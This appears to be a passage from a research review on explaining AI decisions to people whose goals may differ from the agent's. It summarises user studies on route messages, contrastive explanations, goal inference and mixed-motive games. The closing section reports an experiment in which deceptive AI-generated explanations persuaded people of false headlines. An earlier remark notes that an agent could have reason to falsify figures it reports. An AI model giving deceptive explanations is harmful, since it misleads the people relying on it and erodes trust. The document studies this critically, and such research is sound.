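An explainer who knows the listener's goal can test a message before sending it by predicting how the listener would act on it. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) models this process and tests the model in a setting where the explainer and listener share a goal. The explainer sees the whole map of a grid-like dungeon and writes a message to help a partner, who sees only the nearby cells, find a treasure. These messages explain how to reach a goal, not why an agent acted as it did, but they show how an explainer can use a known goal to choose what to say.

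To score a message, a language model converts it into two guides for a simulated traveller: a suggested move for each position, and a map of how promising each position is. The traveller sets out with these guides and gets a new conversion whenever they fail, for instance by leading into dead ends repeatedly. After several attempts, the usefulness of the message is

*U* = −α × average number of conversions − β × shortest successful path + γ × share of attempts that reach the treasure,

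where α, β and γ are weights. The model assumes that explainers choose a message with probability proportional to exp(λ*U*), so a larger λ means a stronger preference for useful messages. Nobody could calculate the path length or the success rate without knowing where the listener wants to go.

Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages for 24 maps, and Zhou and colleagues used *U* to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. Another 50 people rated these messages, 50 navigated without messages, and 150 navigated with one message per map. Messages shortened the path by an average of 7.7 steps compared with no message, and each increase in quality, from bad to medium or medium to good, shortened it by a further 3.7 steps. The people without messages took part in a separate experiment, so the comparison between better and worse messages is more reliable than the comparison with no message.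 People rated messages with higher *U* as more helpful, and message length had no clear effect on the ratings once the analysis accounted for *U*.

The explainers adapted to the listener's difficulties by writing longer messages for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn is a serious setback, but not for maps where the treasure was further away. On hard maps, people rated step-by-step directions lower unless the message also gave a landmark or a general direction, either of which helps a lost traveller.

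A message's score with a simulated listener can differ from how well it works for a real one. The simulated traveller failed to follow some messages that people found helpful, typically because they were long and counted out every step. The score also depends on using the listener's actual goal. If a listener wanted to avoid narrow corridors as well as find the treasure, *U* could be higher for a message that led straight through them.

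### Finding the foil behind a question

Someone who asks "why?" gives a clue to what they expected or wanted, but often doesn't state the foil, the alternative they had in mind. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people infer it. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window although the air conditioning would cool the room better. One group chose which alternative someone had in mind when they asked "why did Sally open the window?" Among the other participants, some judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did, some judged which alternative was most similar to what she did, and some judged what could have happened instead.

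The judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the chosen foils, compared with 37 per cent for similarity and 33 per cent for prior expectation. People therefore seem to consider the outcome when they work out the foil. Once they know that Sally acted to cool the room, they think of other ways she could have cooled it. However, the three kinds of judgement overlapped heavily, and participants chose from three prepared options rather than suggesting their own.

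Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B's most frequent answer matched the participants' in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen 2.5 7B's in 5. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead didn't reliably predict the foils they chose. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the test may understate their ability.

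The participants also had an easier task than a robot would have. Besch and Gerstenberg told them to assume that the questioner knew everything the participants knew, which rules out questions based on a false belief. The experiment also didn't vary the questioner's goal.

### Answering when the foil is unstated

An agent can also answer without settling on one foil. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) develops a method for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose actions using their beliefs about the world, their desires (what they want to achieve) and their intentions (the plans they have committed to). The method uses a goal-plan tree, which breaks each goal into smaller goals and actions. At some points in the tree the agent has to do everything listed below, and at others it chooses one option.

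In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, free and decent coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full explanation has six parts:

- it wants kitchen coffee;
- it has a card of its own;
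- a staff card is available;
- Ann is not in her office;
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's;
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the human asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program removes the reasons that apply equally to both actions. The only two reasons left are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it.

If the human doesn't name a foil, the program lists the actions that could have begun another branch of the same choice. Its answer includes every reason that appears in the explanation for at least one of them. The answer therefore covers the foil the human had in mind if that foil is on the list, but it may be as long as the full explanation. In the coffee example, the agent could have set off for the shop instead, and all six reasons help explain why it didn't.

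Knowing the foil shortens an explanation more when the full explanation is long. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed about the same once the full explanation had more than about 10 parts.

Winikoff also tested full and contrastive explanations on people and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When participants saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

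A wrong foil may account for one of these results. In that scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained that it had a spatula. That explanation answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, but the program left that out. Winikoff therefore suggests letting users specify the foil.

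BDI explanations also help when goals differ, because they separate beliefs from preferences. If the agent says "I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee", a human who would pay for better coffee learns that the agent weighs price and quality differently. The agent can reveal this without knowing the human's preference.

### One question with several possible reasons

Naming the foil does not reveal why the human prefers it. Suppose the robot has taken North and a human asks "why not South?" Before the question, the robot considers three hypotheses equally likely: the human shares its goal and has correct beliefs, the human has *k* = 5, or the human shares its goal but falsely believes that South is as safe as North.

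| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of asking | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, correct beliefs | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Different goal, correct beliefs | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Same goal, false belief about South | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The robot calculates each probability in the last column by multiplying the two numbers before it in the same row and dividing by the sum of these products, which is 0.6. The question makes it less likely that the human already agrees with the choice. It doesn't help the robot tell whether the human has a different goal or a false belief, because the human is equally likely to ask in both cases.

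The robot needs to give the collision figure to a person with a false belief, and the reason for its weight to a person with a different goal. If it guesses wrongly which case applies, it may tell a person with a different goal about obstacles they already know of, or tell a person with a false belief about a weight they already share, leaving the belief uncorrected.

Even if the human asks "why not South?" on ten trips, the two hypotheses stay equally likely, as long as the question is equally probable under both. The robot needs evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than the other, such as a remark that South is clear or a reply to a question about collisions.

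### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Actions can be equally ambiguous. A human who orders the robot to take South may not mind collisions or may not know about the obstacles. A program that assumes the human's beliefs are correct would infer that their *k* is below 12.5, even if it is really 20.

An earlier system kept track of both possibilities. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, designed a household assistant that infers the human's goal while also estimating what the human believes about the surroundings. After each action and message, it updates the probability of each possible goal *g*:

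*P*(*g*) after ∝ *P*(action | *g*) × *P*(message | *g*) × *P*(*g*) before.

The assistant then decides whether to speak. It predicts the human's plan with and without a piece of information, and scores the message as

difference between the two plans − *C*,

where *C* is the cost of communicating. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The assistant scores its own questions in the same way, by how much the answer would change its own plan. Silence scores zero, so the assistant speaks only if a message would change a plan by more than *C*. In one example, it infers that the human needs two plates and two forks, sees the human open the fridge, and says that the plates are on the coffee table.

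In simulated household tasks, working alone took about 56 per cent more steps than working with the GOMA assistant. Ying and colleagues also tested GOMA with 12 people, who each tried five conditions, including a silent assistant and one that shared facts without considering the goal. GOMA sped people up the most. The assistant that ignored the goal was no better than the silent one, because participants stopped paying attention to it. Participants also felt that GOMA understood their goal, but did not feel this about a competing language-model assistant, although both inferred the goal in the same way. The difference was that GOMA mentioned things relevant to the goal. The study was small, but it suggests that people judge whether an agent understands them by what it says.

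Under GOMA's rule, the robot in the building would mention the obstacles to someone with *k* = 20 who thinks South is clear, but not to someone with *k* = 5, who would choose South anyway. If the robot mistakes the first person for the second, it wrongly stays silent, and the person keeps the false belief. Ying and colleagues also assume that the assistant either shares a known goal with the human or adopts the goal it infers. They didn't study an assistant with its own fixed weight for collisions.

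An agent could let people catch its mistakes by showing them what it has inferred. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this in a game with a shared goal. The participant controlled a worker walking to one of several stations, and an agent had to bring the right tool there without knowing which station the worker was heading for. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. With four equally likely stations, a step away from two of them leaves the other two at about 0.48 each. The agent commits to a station only when its probability is above 0.95, so here it moves towards both if it can and otherwise waits.

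Amitai and colleagues analysed data from 279 participants in three groups. One group could always see which stations the agent considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third never saw it. Seeing the agent's inferences made no significant difference to the number of steps (*p* = 0.965), the time taken (*p* = 0.928), reported workload (*p* = 0.235) or satisfaction (*p* = 0.11).

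The paper nevertheless reports that sharing these inferences improved how people perceived the collaboration. The evidence is participants' written comments, which Amitai and colleagues sorted into themes with ChatGPT, with the first author checking the results. Among people who saw no inferences, 36 per cent said they were confused by the agent, and 49 per cent of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence the agent. These comments suggest that people used the information, but they are weaker evidence than the satisfaction scores, which showed no clear improvement.

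Amitai and colleagues suggest that reading the display may have briefly overloaded participants. The display may also have added little, since participants could already see which way the agent was moving. They could correct a wrong inference only by moving differently, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people could tell the agent that it was wrong.

### Learning types of user

An agent that meets many people can use what it learned from earlier users. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) sort people into types and infer a new user's type during the conversation. Their approach extends the form of model reconciliation that learns to predict whether a person will find each step of a robot's behaviour puzzling.

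The program first collects judgements from observers. For each observer, it finds the smallest set of messages that would make all the robot's steps understandable, and it groups observers who need similar messages. To choose the number of groups, it counts how often two observers in the same group judge the same step differently after the same messages. Adding groups reduces these disagreements sharply at first, and the program stops when more groups would reduce them only slightly.

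With a new user, the program starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every judgement the user gives. Like the method it extends, it balances the burden of messages against the number of steps that remain puzzling. If one type needs an explanation for a step and another doesn't, the robot may do better to show the step without one and learn the user's type from the reaction.

In simulations of a rescue robot with five types of supervisor, a program given the supervisor's type had an average penalty of 1.73 when a message and a puzzling step were penalised equally. The average was 0.93 higher for a program that had to infer the type, and 12.06 higher for one that treated all supervisors as a single type.

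Soni and colleagues then tested the method with 40 people. Each participant learned a description of the rescue task that contained the false beliefs of one user type, for instance that refuelling was unnecessary and that puddles could damage the robot. Half received explanations for their inferred type, and half received explanations designed to satisfy every type.

| Average result | Explanations for every type | Explanations for the inferred type |
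|---|---|---|
| Interaction time | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Steps still puzzling at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The broader explanations contained what each participant needed, so the participants who received them probably overlooked or forgot some of it among the other messages. However, the conditions favoured the personalised method, because the researchers assigned the types themselves and trained the program on simulated people who had exactly the same false beliefs. Real users may not fall into such neat groups.

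These types also differ in what people believe about the robot's rewards, not in what they want. The program can separate types only if they find different steps puzzling. In another simulated task, it merged two types because neither found any steps puzzling. It would make the same mistake with the technician, grouping him with people who agree with the robot's weight, because he disagrees with it but isn't puzzled by North. To separate them, the program would have to ask people which route they wanted as well as which they expected.

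### Asking about the goal

The robot can use the break-even weight to ask whether the human would accept a 12.5-minute delay to avoid one collision. If the human who asked about South says no, the robot can conclude that they have a different goal. If they say yes, the probability that they have a false belief rises from 0.44 to 0.8, and the probability that they already agree with the robot is 0.2. Either answer lets the robot personalise its explanation of the route. The answer can be misleading, however, because people may find it harder to judge an imagined trade-off than one they actually face.

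An agent can also show the human the parts of its decision and ask which one they dispute. The robot could give the figures for both routes and the weight it used. If the human objects to the collision figure for South, the two disagree about a fact and can check the corridor or the collision log, but if the human objects to the weight, they disagree about the goal. The robot can tell from one reply which kind of disagreement it is, whereas the original question left both equally likely.

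Winikoff suggests making BDI agents' explanations interactive too, using a dialogue model from Dennis and Oren. In the coffee example, the human might dispute the claim that Ann is out or the preference for free coffee over good coffee. The agent could then discuss that part of the explanation and leave out the other five. This requires people to identify what they disagree with, which is harder when they see only the agent's behaviour.

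### Explaining what the agent is unsure about

An agent can also explain a gap in its knowledge so that the human can fill it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm that learns a goal from demonstrations. A person guides the arm by hand as it carries a mug of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the mug upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the arm gets to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to the distance.

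Their model gives each feature of the task, such as the distance to the laptop, a weight θᵢ for how much the person cares about it and a number βᵢ for how consistently they attend to it. The probability of a demonstrated path τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total for feature *i* along the path. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. If the product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have attended to it, and further demonstrations of the same kind can't show which.

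The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It judges what counts as a large variation using simulated demonstrations in which each feature either did or didn't matter. A language model can first filter out features that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with this in mind. It then learns about the named feature mainly from the new demonstrations, and about the other features mainly from the old ones.

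Merker and colleagues tested the message with 12 participants and a real robot arm. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions.

- In the unguided condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without further information.
- In the rollout condition, the robot first carried out the task as it had learned it.
- In the explanation condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

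On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 in the explanation condition. It got worse by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation condition was significantly better than either of the others.

Much of this advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. It could give extra weight to the named feature only in the explanation condition, because only that condition specified what the person should focus on. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, even the demonstrations from the explanation condition made the learned reward worse, by 0.017. A clear question can therefore help the agent interpret a response, even if it doesn't improve the response much.

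The explanation did change what people concentrated on. After receiving it, participants mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas after watching a rollout they often misidentified the problem. However, they didn't find the explanation condition significantly less demanding. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked the rollout found it easier to correct a path they had just seen.

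Merker and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was modest and that their model treats attention as fixed throughout a session. In the study with people, the robot always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens after a wrong diagnosis. Participants learned beforehand that all four features mattered, which ruled out true indifference to any of them. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters and collect demonstrations only if it does.

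### A wrong inference or an extra question

Whether an agent should guess the human's goal or ask for it depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot in the building is free to follow the human's goal and has just heard "why not South?" The probability is 0.44 that the human has *k* = 5 and 0.56 that they have *k* = 20, with or without a false belief. The wrong route is 3 minutes worse for either person by their own measure.

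If the robot stays with North, the expected loss is 0.44 × 3, or about 1.3 minutes. If it switches to South, the expected loss is about 1.7 minutes. An accurate answer to a question about the human's weight would prevent the loss, so the question is worthwhile if answering it takes the human less than 1.3 minutes. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, an expected loss of 0.3 minutes remains, and asking saves about one minute on average.

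In general, the agent should ask an accurate question if

probability of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question.

If asking takes 15 seconds, the robot should ask unless it is at least 92 per cent sure of the right route. If the human will make the same trip 20 times, a wrong guess could waste 60 minutes in total, so the robot should ask even if it is 99 per cent sure. The robot has less reason to ask if the human can easily correct it. For example, the human may only have to repeat a question if the robot guesses wrong about which explanation to give, whereas a wrong route wastes a trip.

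A question takes time to answer and can also feel like an interruption. Amitai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt this way when a robot asked about their intentions, although the question didn't measurably interfere with their work. Unnecessary messages can also make people ignore later ones, as they did in the GOMA experiment when the assistant disregarded their goal. One question may not be enough for a human with several objectives, because each objective has its own weight. A trade-off explanation doesn't require knowing the goal, and it may have fewer drawbacks than guessing or asking when it contains few figures and the human has time to read them.

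Asking also assumes that people answer honestly, which they may not do if the agent only partly follows their wishes. Suppose the robot's owner lets it use the average of its own weight and the human's. If the robot's weight is 20 and the human's is 5, the average is 12.5, and the robot is indifferent between the routes. If the human claims to have *k* = 0, the average falls to 10 and the robot takes South. A robot that believed this answer would get the human's goal wrong and overstate how bad North is for them. The participants in these experiments had no reason to exaggerate in this way, because they either shared the agent's goal or worked with an agent that adopted theirs.

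## Experiments with people who may not share the agent's goal

In most user studies of explanations, participants either share the agent's goal or have no goal of their own. Some of the exceptions test whether people can tell that an agent's choice is bad for them. Others record how satisfied people are, which action they favour or what they come to believe.

### Judging a plan by assigned preferences

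Sukkerd and colleagues tested their trade-off explanations in a scenario where a robot proposed a route for delivering a package in a building. Each participant received a cost profile, which gave a price in dollars for each unit of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Participants decided whether the route was the best available according to their profile and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

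The robot shared the participant's goal in half of the scenarios, where it planned with the participant's own cost profile. In the rest, it planned with randomly chosen weights that differed from the participant's. Participants didn't know which kind of route they were looking at. It was as if someone with *k* = 5 had to judge routes from several robots, some with *k* = 5 and some with *k* = 20. The explanation program used only the robot's weights, so the robot had no separate record of the human's goal.

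Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 7 who couldn't apply their cost profile or misjudged an easy test problem. A control group of 49 saw each route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 participants also received explanations with one to three alternatives. Everyone judged three routes, which gave 297 answers.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each condition changed the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. Explanations multiplied the odds by 3.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), and a mismatch in goals multiplied them by 0.36 (0.19 to 0.70). Sukkerd and colleagues write that participants were "0.36 times less likely" to be correct under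 a mismatch, but 0.36 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. For a typical participant and question, the regression coefficients imply these probabilities of a correct answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's goal matches the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's goal differs | 44% | 75% |

A mismatch in goals therefore made a correct answer about a third less likely without explanations and about a sixth less likely with them. Explanations made a correct answer 1.3 times as likely when the goals matched and 1.7 times as likely when they differed, so the figure of 3.8 also should not be read as a ratio of probabilities.

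Explanations added 31 percentage points when the goals were mismatched and 21 when they matched, but this difference comes partly from the form of the regression, which assumes that explanations multiply the odds by the same factor in both cases. Sukkerd and colleagues made this assumption after finding no statistically significant interaction, meaning no clear sign that the factor differed. This is weak evidence that the factor was the same. Judging by the reported standard errors, the interaction estimate would have been too imprecise for the study to reliably detect a benefit twice as large in one case as in the other, and it would usually have missed one. The study does show that explanations help across a mix of matched and mismatched cases, and that a mismatch makes the judgement harder.

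Part of the difficulty may be that people tend to accept what the robot proposes. Accepting every route would be right only when the goals matched. The probabilities in the table imply that people without explanations accepted 68 per cent of the suitable routes and 56 per cent of the unsuitable ones, so they could barely tell them apart. With explanations, people accepted 89 per cent of the suitable routes and only 25 per cent of the unsuitable ones. People without explanations knew the robot's figures but had to find any better route on the map themselves. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the program used the robot's weights to choose the alternatives.

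Participants were wrong more often when the robot was following someone else's priorities, but they were about as confident in their answers. A difference in goals changed average confidence by only 0.01 points (*p* = 0.89), while explanations raised it by 0.42 points.

### Recognising the agent's goal

The delivery robot's explanations named its objectives. When an agent's goal isn't stated, people have to recognise it before they can notice that it differs from their own. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of reinforcement-learning agents help people recognise the agents' goals.

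One experiment used four agents trained to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward function. One was rewarded for every dot it ate, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and another for every moment it survived. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and picked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

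The 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind helped them understand the agent's goal.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
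| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals. The descriptions of expected rewards did well for one goal, losing a life, which participants identified 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with these descriptions averaged about 30 per cent.

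Participants' ratings did not reliably reflect how much they had understood. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these led to the second-highest accuracy. Only 20.8 per cent of the 48 very confident answers given with the next-action sentences were correct, compared with 60.3 per cent of those given with the videos. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with other tasks also found weak performance alongside high confidence.

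The mistakes suggest that people may expect an agent to want what a human player would want. After reading about an agent's next action, participants chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues propose a preference for human-like goals as a hypothesis that needs more research. If they are right, people will be worst at recognising the goals they least expect to share. Even with the videos, participants correctly identified the agent trying to lose a life in only 45 of 100 answers.

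Participants had no stake in the game and the agents had no information about them, so this was neither a shared-goal nor a mismatched-goal setting. The task was easier than ordinary use because participants chose from a list of four goals, but harder because each question covered a single moment instead of a whole game. Some participants wrote that the instructions or explanations had confused them, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. The results therefore don't set a limit on how well people can recognise goals, but they do show that explaining an agent's next action can leave its goal unclear. An engineer who knows the reward function could often do better by stating it.

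### Losing out in a joint decision

People may object when a system that serves a group overrides their own preferences, even if they know exactly what it is maximising. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) studied how explanations affect people in this position.

In one of their examples, several people share a storage depot with limited space, and each states how much they value storing each item. A program chooses the items with the highest total value and leaves out Alice's bed. When Alice asks why, the program solves the problem again with her bed included. To keep the new solution close to the original, it maximises

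α × quality of the solution − β × number of changes,

where quality here is mainly the total value of the stored items, and α and β set the balance between the two aims. Suppose the new solution replaces Bob's bed, which he values at 4, with Alice's, which she values at 2. A full explanation lists both changes and their values. An abstract explanation states only that the total would fall by 2.

The choice of α and β affects how reasonable the original decision looks. Suppose the program could also make room for Alice's bed by removing two of Carol's chairs, which she values at 1.5 each. The total would fall by only 1, but this solution would take three changes instead of two. If the program puts quality first, Alice gets the explanation about the chairs. If it puts few changes first, she gets the one about Bob's bed. Both explanations are true, but the second makes her request seem to lower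 the group's total by twice as much. Zehtabi and colleagues put quality first in their user study, which is the fairer choice.

In one experiment, 207 computer science students each received two or three scenarios drawn from four tasks: storage, assigning jobs, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles. The solution was always very unfavourable to the participant. The program and the participant had different goals, but the program had used the participant's assigned preferences as inputs. Participants rated their satisfaction with the solution and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, read an explanation, and rated both again. For comparison, some read only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".

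The table gives average satisfaction followed by average desire to complain.

| Task | Before | After the apology | After an abstract explanation | After a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Assigning jobs | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
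| Vehicle routing | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

In all four tasks, both kinds of contrastive explanation raised satisfaction and reduced the desire to complain significantly more than the apology did, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just getting a reply. Participants had still lost out, even though they now had a reason, and their average satisfaction never reached the middle of the scale.

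The study can't show whether participants became better judges of the solution, because the solution was always the best one for the group. Alice has good reason to drop her complaint if Bob would lose more from storing her bed than she would gain. But she would have good reason to complain if the program had made a mistake or favoured Bob without justification. A test of understanding would include some faulty solutions and check whether people were still willing to complain about those after an explanation. Without such cases, complaints could fall because participants understood the solution better or because the explanations persuaded them to accept it regardless of its merits.

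In a second study, with 40 computer science students and graduates, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their full contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones from a method by Korikov and Beck. A counterfactual explanation describes how participants' own inputs would have had to differ for them to get what they wanted. In the storage task, the desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 after contrastive explanations and to 3.81 after counterfactual ones, a significant difference. In the wedding task, it fell to about 2.6 with both.

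Zehtabi and colleagues also conclude that their explanations improved satisfaction more. The wedding task provides little evidence for this, since satisfaction averaged 3.23 before any explanation, 3.09 after a contrastive one and 3.00 after a counterfactual one. Counterfactual explanations may also encourage people to exaggerate when goals conflict. If Alice learns that her bed would have gone in had she valued it at 5, she has a reason to overstate its value next time.

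### Playing on the agent's side against rivals

In many situations the parties' interests only partly overlap, so each has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) develops explanations for such situations and tests them in two games.

One experiment used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a European great power before the First World War. Players need allies to gain territory but are also rivals, and everyone moves at the same time. In the version used here they can't talk, so their moves also serve as signals. If Austria helps Turkey hold a city against Italy, Turkey can infer that Austria may cooperate again.

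To explain a move by Austria, a program simulates the next turn many times. Austria makes the same move each time, and the program draws the other players' moves from models of how they play. For each player, it scores each outcome as

reward from this turn + γ × estimated value of the resulting position,

where γ sets how much the future counts. The utility explanation gives each player's average score, so it shows whom the move is likely to help or hurt.

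The shared-interest explanation comes from simulations in which Austria's move also varies. For each pair of players, the program calculates the correlation between their scores, which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose four simulated turns gave these results:

| Simulated turn | Austria | Turkey | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Austria and Turkey tend to do well together (a correlation of 0.8), whereas Italy does worse whenever Austria does better (a correlation of −1). This correlation measures how far two parties' goals agree in a particular situation. It depends on how everyone plays as well as on what they want, so two players can become friends when a common enemy appears, even if their goals haven't changed.

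Orner and colleagues checked the measure against two human players, who named the friendliest and most hostile powers on 30 boards. Rankings based on the correlations scored between 0.66 and 0.81 for agreement with the players' choices, where 1 is a perfect match. Random rankings scored between 0.55 and 0.58.

For the user study, 26 people who knew the rules were recruited, and the answers of 23 were analysed. Participants considered three boards, each with a different kind of explanation and two strategies, one with a higher expected score than the other. Before and after each explanation, they rated how willing they were to choose each strategy and how well they understood its effects on friends and enemies. The percentages show how many participants changed their ratings in the expected direction.

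| Explanation | More willing to choose the better strategy | Less willing to choose the worse strategy | Higher rating of own understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other players' likely moves | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Utilities and shared interests | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| Both together | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All the changes were statistically significant except the rise in understanding after seeing only the likely moves. The comparison between kinds of explanation is less reliable because only 22 people answered the question about understanding, so the gap between 23 and 41 per cent is only 4 people.

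The other game drew on the prisoner's dilemma. Three suspects in a robbery exchange private messages, and then each declares the other two innocent or guilty. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't bind the players. Language-model agents played the suspects, with the personalities of a con artist, a trusting "simple person" and a selfish but fairly honest politician. Orner and colleagues analysed answers from 33 graduate-level computer science students, who read the conversations so far and judged which of two messages an agent should send next.

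After seeing the utilities and shared interests, participants moved towards the message with the higher expected score in 73 per cent of cases and away from it in 5 per cent. Their view of which other agent was more friendly and trustworthy moved in the expected direction in 59 per cent of cases and in the opposite direction in 9 per cent. They rated their understanding of the messages' influence higher in 30 per cent of cases and lower in about 8 per cent.

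In both studies, participants took the side of the agent whose action the program explained, so nobody received an explanation from a rival. The games had mixed motives, but the participants and the agent shared a goal, which the agent did not have to infer because the rules fixed it. The utility explanation covers every player, so in principle Italy could use the same figures to see how much Austria's move would harm Italy. Austria would then have a reason to withhold or falsify them.

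The results also show that people followed the explanations, not that their decisions improved. Orner and colleagues used the same expected scores to decide which option was better and to build the explanation. If the simulations had been wrong, participants might have moved just as readily towards a bad strategy. Such errors are possible. In the robbery game, predicting each agent's reply by always taking the most likely next word sometimes led to outcomes that were unlikely in normal play, so the researchers left predicted actions out of that user study.

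### Explanations from a system that works against the user

Several experiments have tested what happens when people follow an explainer that is working against them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used explanations generated by GPT-3, an early large language model. The 1,192 participants saw 20 news headlines or trivia statements and rated the truth of each from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each one true or false, and participants could revise their rating. One group saw only the label, while the other also saw an explanation. About half the feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end.

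For false headlines, a deceptive label alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Adding an explanation therefore misled people more than the wrong label alone. The trivia results need more caution, because one of the printed examples lists "the black box in a plane is black" as true. The supposedly deceptive explanation was correct that flight recorders are bright orange.

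Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it does not necessarily mean that lies are intrinsically more convincing. People who already lean towards the right answer have less room on the scale to move towards it than away from it, so a deceptive explanation can change their ratings more than an honest one can.

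These participants had no reason to expect deception, unlike the listeners in models of cheap talk. If they had known that half of the labels were deceptive, they could have learned nothing from a label alone. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected from deception, and people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

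Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is correct. "North is best because South has obstacles" is invalid, since obstacles alone don't settle whether the delay is worthwhile. People might notice that gap but miss a false collision figure in an otherwise valid argument.

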